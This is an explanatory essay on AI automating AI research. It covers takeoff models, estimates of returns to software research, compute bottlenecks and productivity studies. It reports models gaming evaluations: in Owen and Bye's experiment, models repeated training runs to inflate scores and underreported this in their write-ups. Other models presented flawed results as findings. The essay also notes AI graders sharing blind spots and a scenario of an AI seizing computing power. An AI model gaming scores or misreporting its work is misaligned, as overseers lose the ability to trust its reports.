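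Companies use similar graders to judge work that agents have finished. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude counts a Claude Code session as successful if it clearly completed the user's task without needing correction. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. OpenAI uses an agent to classify its researchers' sessions in much the same way. It also found that success rates had generally risen, though people still often had to step in on longer tasks.

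These graders make it possible to study thousands of sessions, but they could share the weaknesses of the agents they grade. If Claude misses a type of mistake when it writes code, another copy may miss it when judging the result. OpenAI reduces this problem by counting only tasks where it can find out what really happened. That makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge, where agents may well do worse.

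Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change takes effect. The company ran the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs.

Yang told Der Spiegel that self-improvement still depends on people, and his second reason was that AI is weak at evaluating its own results. The experiment that Owen and Bye describe is a clear example. When the two models could not find a better training method, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. Picking the best of many scores partly rewards luck, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine, so even a useless method can look good. With ten runs and ordinary random variation, the best score averages about one and a half standard deviations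 above the mean.

Both models wrote in their reasoning that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, someone who accepted the reported scores would have put a worthless method into the next model.

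### Communicating findings

The write-ups in the same experiment show why this phase is not among the easiest to automate, even though language models have been able to write fluent summaries since before 2023. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing, for some of the measurements. Both explained their methods in detail, although the methods had very little effect, and both barely acknowledged the older work they drew on. Owen and Bye found few outright false statements, but they had to check everything, which used up much of the time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

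Agents also communicate with each other, as they did in Anthropic's project on weak supervision. Epoch AI points out that this may make some human tasks unnecessary without anyone automating them. For example, a researcher writes a memo because colleagues cannot read all the work behind it, but agents may have other ways to exchange results.

People talk to each other less as a result. One Anthropic employee described work as a "gift economy of small favors", in which colleagues would ask one another for help getting a script to run. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favor in return, but the employee saw each request to Claude as a lost chance to work with another person.

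People still handle communication with the public, and they leave out a great deal. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative blacked out. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly how fast the company is moving, but not much about which parts of the work agents have changed most. Even METR, which saw the hidden evidence, found that much of it was open to several interpretations.

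### Many copies and a separate successor

A company that uses agents in this way runs many copies of the same model at once. One copy might repair a data preparation script while another monitors a training run and a third reviews a code change. None of the copies becomes more capable by doing this work. Once their work passes tests and people approve it, it goes into the training code, data and rewards for a successor. The company then trains the successor, which has its own weights, and gives it the old model's jobs.

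AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that the older vision of recursive self-improvement "captured something essential while misunderstanding the mechanism". More capable AI does help to produce more capable AI, but through companies automating one research task after another rather than through a single intelligence improving itself.

AI can also improve the hardware that models run on, which is separate from any model's code. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has used AI to improve chip designs by up to about 14% on a measure that combines power use, performance and area. Better chips would help any model that runs on them, including a competitor's.

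Some experiments come closer to a program that edits itself. In one, Self-Rewriting, which Huxiu also describes, a model with 27 billion weights edited those weights directly. It improved over eight successive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on math problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on a test with images from 7% to 70%. Smaller models did not improve or got worse, and nobody has shown that the method can replace ordinary training.

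## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Agents at AI companies help build the models that will run the next agents. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on two opposing effects. A better model speeds up work on its successor, but further improvements take more work to find because developers have already made the easiest ones. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is. Economists call the balance between them the returns to research. Good assumed that the returns were high enough for an explosion, and Chalmers stated this assumption explicitly in his proportionality thesis, but neither expressed it as a measurable quantity.

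### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive reasoning, described this feedback in equations long before Chalmers wrote about it. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of AI self-improvement as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises until the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) modelled progress in hardware. The computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that machines as capable as people would eventually join them. Cheaper computers would then mean more artificial computer scientists, who would make computers cheaper still.

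Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power per dollar and *S* the yearly spending on artificial scientists. His two equations are

d*c*/d*t* = *S* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173 × *c*

The number 0.173 is chosen so that *x* doubles every four years when *c* is 1. For any positive spending, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if the yearly budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21 with a hundredth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

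Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 by 2025, so that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million. If the software existed by then, his equations showed the community's size reaching infinity in about 2036 with spending of $10 million a year. He did not take this literally, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

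The second equation is the weak point because it implies that a community of constant size could keep doubling computing power every four years forever, as if the work never got harder. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite evidence against this from computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a constant rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

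### Yudkowsky's two outcomes

Yudkowsky did not think equations could predict the course of a takeoff, but he thought he could say something about its general shape. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post from the time of his debate with Hanson, starts from the difference between spending a bond's interest, which keeps the yearly income constant, and reinvesting it, which makes the income compound. Human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially through what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement. He thought it would be odd if an AI that also rewrote its own methods of thinking produced the same curve.

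He wrote that such a process should either "peter out rapidly", because improvements stop leading to others, "or else go FOOM", meaning rise extremely fast. A gradual rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought a system was unlikely to pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky's claim depends on the human timescale as well as the shape of a curve. In the post, he counts an AI as "flatlined" if it would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. In a comment below, he explained that the human timescale was the keyhole, because to humans the AI would be either so slow that something was obviously holding it back or too fast to follow. He also thought an AI could switch from one to the other. If it rented or took over 10,000 times as much computing power, it might improve itself only ten times as fast, but every later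 improvement would benefit all the new machines.

One reader objected at the time, pointing out that the equation for compound interest works with any growth rate and has no threshold separating fast growth from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff when he had also written that nobody could predict the trajectory quantitatively. He answered that estimating the size of a target is easier than predicting an asteroid's path. That is true, but a small target is hard to hit only if the possible paths are spread widely around it, and he had no estimate of the spread.

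Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the matter as an open research problem. He called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number in a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. It works like the *r* in the domino calculation. Yudkowsky described three positions on AI in the same terms:

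- If *k* is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more power for each further gain, so millions of artificial geniuses might achieve little more than one.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries, and AI would gradually raise the growth rate.
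- If *k* is well above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to become drastically harder to improve.

He still defended the third position, but he now presented an argument for the middle one, which in 2008 he had mostly dismissed as a coincidence. The economy is a real but imperfect example of the middle position. Growing effort roughly balanced growing difficulty for a long time, but people could not use their discoveries to make their own brains faster. The argument from evolution has a similar weakness, because natural selection and engineering find improvements in very different ways.

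Fermi's reactor also shows that *k* alone does not determine the speed of growth. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question to a single line:

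rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so optimization power rises with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

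The formula accounts for both effort and difficulty, but using it requires measuring intelligence on a numerical scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly over time. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. If effort were constant, recalcitrance would be constant on the Elo scale and falling on the more basic one.

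### Deriving the threshold

Recent models mostly avoid this problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, so that *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much work of the same standard. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. With constant factors left out, the usual equation is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where the growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. Economists usually take it to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Solomonoff had guessed the opposite for AI, since the parts of one large machine can share ideas much more fully than separate people can. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *R* stays the same and β is positive,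 growth slows down as *A* rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, which researchers write as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. The domino calculation used *r* for a different quantity, whose threshold was also 1. Solomonoff's model reaches infinity on any budget because it has no β.

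Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 1, β is 1/*r*, and this last factor is 2^(1/*r* − 1). The table shows the results when the first doubling takes one year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14.5 years |
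| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

At *r* = 2, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second about 8.5, the third 6 and the fourth about 4.2. The whole infinite series adds up to

12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

By then, *A* would be infinite. The mathematical model must fail earlier, because the eleventh doubling would take about 11 days and the twenty-first less than nine hours, which is too short to pre-train a large AI model. Software also cannot become infinitely efficient on a fixed number of chips, so *r* must eventually fall below 1.

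### Is steady growth unlikely?

Perfectly steady growth in this model requires a coincidence, that *r* is exactly 1, and to that extent the equations support Yudkowsky. But growth changes only gradually as *r* moves away from 1. As *r* goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the time for a thousandfold gain falls from 14.5 years to 7.7, and someone living through the first few doublings would have trouble telling these cases apart. Even at *r* = 0.5, *A* keeps growing by the same amount every year, though the doublings soon become very slow. Gradual improvement therefore occurs across a fairly wide range of values around 1, and it is unlikely only if *r* is probably far from 1.

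Growth could also become steady for a reason unrelated to *r*. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for one round of the feedback loop can shrink towards zero. If each round improves the system by the same percentage, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, then settles into a faster exponential once they reach their minimum length. This steady phase requires no fine tuning. Growth later levels off as the system nears some limit.

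Steady growth of this sort might still be much too fast for people to follow. If each round took a month and improved the system by 50%, the system would improve about 130-fold in a year. Yudkowsky's claim about human timescales could therefore be right even if his claim about diminishing returns was wrong.

Ord concludes from the same analysis that nobody can tell from the returns over a limited period whether a process will end in an explosion. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many readers of the economic models would expect it to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without that happening.

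### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers look at periods when software improved at a roughly steady rate. Improvements were getting harder to find, so research effort must have grown just fast enough to compensate. In the equation, *R*^λ then rises as fast as *A*^β, which gives

*r* = λ/β = (number of doublings of *A*) / (number of doublings of *R*)

If software becomes four times as efficient while the number of researchers doubles, *r* is 2.

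Epoch AI described methods for measuring whether each improvement makes the next one easier in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and tried them on chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the estimates to three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published another estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The newest paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), compared the earlier figures with one based mainly on the cost of running models.

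| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, their third area, is 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

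Tadepalli's figure comes from two rates of change. The computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithms of these factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives 1.07. The staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, but the main efficiency figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Published estimates of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of ten, and this uncertainty affects the result more than all the other inputs combined.

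Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over new kinds of research task as well as becoming more efficient at the old ones. In the simple model, which lacks this condition, enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli estimates the returns on progress in taking over new tasks from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and gets a central value of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both kinds of progress, which occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

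The size of an explosion is hard to infer from an *r* above 1 alone, because it also depends on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden guess that, once AI has taken over all AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches effective limits. In their model, this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

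Chan and colleagues estimate how fast AI progress might accelerate by averaging Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the one before, and progress would become ten times as fast after about 23 months.

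These estimates could also be wrong in ways their ranges do not capture. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates measure progress in pre-training and exclude gains from better post-training and harnesses, so the true *r* could be higher.

It could also be lower, because computing power grew rapidly while researchers collected the data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a large part of the measured gains may come from a few innovations that work best in very large training runs, or from better data. If so, software would improve more slowly once computing power stopped growing, which is the situation the models are meant to describe.

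### More researchers with the same chips

The derivation of *r* treats researchers as the only input to research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. These researchers would test their ideas by training models, but the number of chips available for experiments would not grow along with them.

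How much this matters depends on whether additional thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. If σ is 0.5, the standard formula is

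effective research = 2*LC* / (*L* + *C*)

When *L* rises to a million and *C* stays at 1, output does not quite double, because the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for chips. If σ is 2, the same increase multiplies output by about 250,000.

When σ is above 1, the threshold for an explosion is still *r* > 1. When σ is below 1, fixed computing power limits effective research, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu point out that if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion. Other fields have needed more and more researchers, which suggests that β is positive.

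When σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the contribution counts towards *r*. If labour and experiments contribute equally, an estimate of 1.89 becomes about 0.95, just below the threshold.

Existing estimates of σ range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. Much of the disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose an algorithm becomes twice as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from small models of a fixed size, they can now run twice as many experiments. But the company can also train a leading model that is twice as large. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, researchers can't run any more of them than before. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible in this second case.

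Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at this or find improvements that need no experiments at all. But researchers using only small experiments would have underestimated the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because its advantage over earlier designs is fairly small in small training runs and large in big ones. Cost limited even Weco's ignition test, whose experiments were tiny compared with training a leading model.

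AI companies could help settle the dispute by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running agents, because outsiders have only incomplete figures. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its result of 49% applies only if the automated researchers have enough chips to test their ideas.

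## What limits the overall speed-up

The estimates of *r* apply to a future in which AI does all the research. In 2026 AI does only some of the research, so the overall pace also depends on human work and the supply of chips. Anthropic's agents can make a small training program run about 52 times as fast, but the company as a whole was developing AI only about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, according to AP's report on METR's assessment.

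### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any process with several parts. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 80 for writing code and running experiments, and 20 for choosing what to try, checking results and discussing them. If agents do the first part 10 times as fast, it takes 8 days and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the other 20 days of work, so the project can't go more than 5 times as fast.

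After the agents' tenfold speed-up, the slower work takes up most of the time, 20 of the remaining 28 days. Doubling the agents' speed again would save 4 days, while doubling the speed of the other work would save 10.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for new proposals. The agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in the software that trains Gemini. This made one kernel, a small routine that runs repeatedly, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

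AI improved the training of the models it runs on, but this feedback loop is weak. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%. The effect on engineers' work was larger. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments, but it is only one part of an engineer's job.

Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to organisations and has already run into the limit it describes. As engineers produced more code with Claude, human review of that code became a bottleneck. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Having Claude review code as well eases the first problem. The ceiling on the overall speed-up can rise in this way, because *p* grows whenever AI takes over some of the remaining work.

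The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of whatever now takes less time, so the amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of useful software.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at each stage of software development. They followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and work on code together. The first of three generations of AI tools completes code as a developer types, the second consists of agents that work alongside the developer, and the third consists of agents that carry out a task alone. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three.

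The effect shrank at every later stage:

| Output per developer | With all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues say this pattern arises because people still have to review the changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two count equally and human effort stays the same, ten times as much code raises the next stage's output by only about 26%, and a thousand times as much raises it by almost the same amount.

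The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. To account for this, the researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They also repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI and found no such jump. A count of releases ignores how much each release contains, so the true gain in finished software could be more than 30%.

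But the researchers found little sign of hidden gains in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but total use of them in the first three months after launch did not. Either the additional apps are worse or people have been slow to discover them, and the data don't show which.

AI companies do not need the public to discover their research code, so they avoid that last bottleneck. They still have to review code and decide which changes go into the next model. The 30% figure is a poor forecast for them, but it shows that counting code can give a very different figure from counting results.

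### How much faster people work

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. According to Fortune, 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they were already working on, and could use AI for half of them. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second experiment that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, coding agents were in wide use. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

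METR considers these results unreliable because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case the experiment required doing them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble tracking how long each task took. The true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much larger.

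Researchers can avoid these refusals by estimating afterwards how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model made such estimates for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. AI appeared to cut the time these tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The author regards this as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and thinks the real gain was substantially lower.

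Time saved overstates the gain when people use AI for work that they would never have done by hand. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimate for OpenAI's Codex software. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so the estimate overstates what it gained.

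METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to try to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

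Anthropic's internal poll in March 2026 produced a higher figure. The median respondent among 130 people on its research teams estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The poll covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude tasks they took on only because they had AI. But Anthropic suspects many respondents did not think carefully about this distinction, and expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

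### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies, though colleagues disagree with some of the analysis.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI has not helped with the other half. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because even instant coding would only free enough time to double the other work. Any code beyond that would be useless. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code is still worth something without more of the other work, or that engineers produce a lot of code of little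 use.

For the first case, Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which research output is

code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of time that used to go on coding. With *β* at one half and 8 times as much code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on *β*, which Kwa set by asking people what seemed reasonable. If coding took 30% of the time, the factor would be about 1.9, and if it took 70%, about 4.3.

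The overall speed-up depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. It is close to 2.8 either way, because any estimate has to fit the eightfold rise in code written. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have written 8 times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would have left them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they would have switched most of their time to coding, so a modest speed-up in coding would account for the rise.

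AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and correcting for this reduces the factor to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the data were sparse. Correcting for both reduces the factor to about 2, while Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

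This reading is reasonable, though the number is imperfect. The reading assumes that people divide their time to benefit the research most, but Kwa admits that they may write extra code because it is convenient or fun. For example, METR staff have used agents to diagram all the dependencies in a project, which nobody would have done by hand.

### From one researcher to a whole company

A company whose researchers each get 2.5 times as much done does not develop AI 2.5 times as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Kwa cites an estimate that progress is roughly proportional to

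labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, speeding up each researcher by a factor of 2.5 speeds up the whole company by a factor of about 1.7. Doubling the company's pace would require speeding up each researcher by a factor of about 3.5. These figures fit Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling. METR's October figure measures something different because it compares Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when its staff already used coding agents.

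Computing power has been tripling every year, according to Kwa. By the same formula, that growth alone would multiply the pace by about 1.6 each year, nearly as much as the agents' entire contribution. This makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to, for example, the record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI expects chips to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

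An episode at OpenAI that month suggests that chips were already scarce. The company restricted the use of its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly shifted to work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If a lack of ideas or labour had been the main limit, more of the chips would probably have stood idle.

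Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on faster progress.

Outsiders would need better data to settle how much each of these limits matters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, including:

- how researchers divide their time
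- how a company divides its computing power
- how its spending is split between people and capital such as chips
- how often AI makes high-stakes decisions
- how many mistakes escape human review.

Data on how researchers spend their time would help with Kwa's calculation. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should now spend less than half their time on it, perhaps as little as 17%, whereas if it is a good substitute, they might spend more than 80%. Companies could measure this with time-tracking software or a simple survey. They may not want competitors to see the results, so Chan and colleagues suggest that they report some metrics confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published.

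No single metric would be enough. A company might report that its researchers spend less time coding, but this could mean that agents write good code or that people have stopped checking it. The number of mistakes that escape review would help show which. For surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded and less biased answers than employees judging their own work.

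### Research judgement

As agents take over coding and experiments, more of the remaining time goes on research judgement, which means choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and dropping dead ends. Anthropic tested part of this skill using its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a choice that led the session off course. It gave Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, with access to the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

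Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of winning. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

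If these two rates held in general, the model would win more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at over two thirds of such moments. That seems unlikely for experienced staff. The judge was also a version of Claude, and may have favoured suggestions like Claude's. The test supports the claim that newer models choose better than older ones more strongly than the claim that they choose better than people.

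OpenAI's records for the six months to July 2026 show that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a brief correction to a new plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking people did. But it does mean that a researcher could not hand over half a day's work and expect to return to a finished result.

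In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to hand over some of its own work in full, giving six models 11 tasks and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake.

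One mistake was a failure of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in the experiment. A person who noticed that a fifth of the results were missing would probably have checked the settings first.

Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

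Epoch AI's tasks were mostly short, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. They used papers that two teams of researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers on the web. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for chips. It had to write its own paper, which the original researchers graded as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

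The agent did all the engineering without help, but the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the original researchers had taken. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

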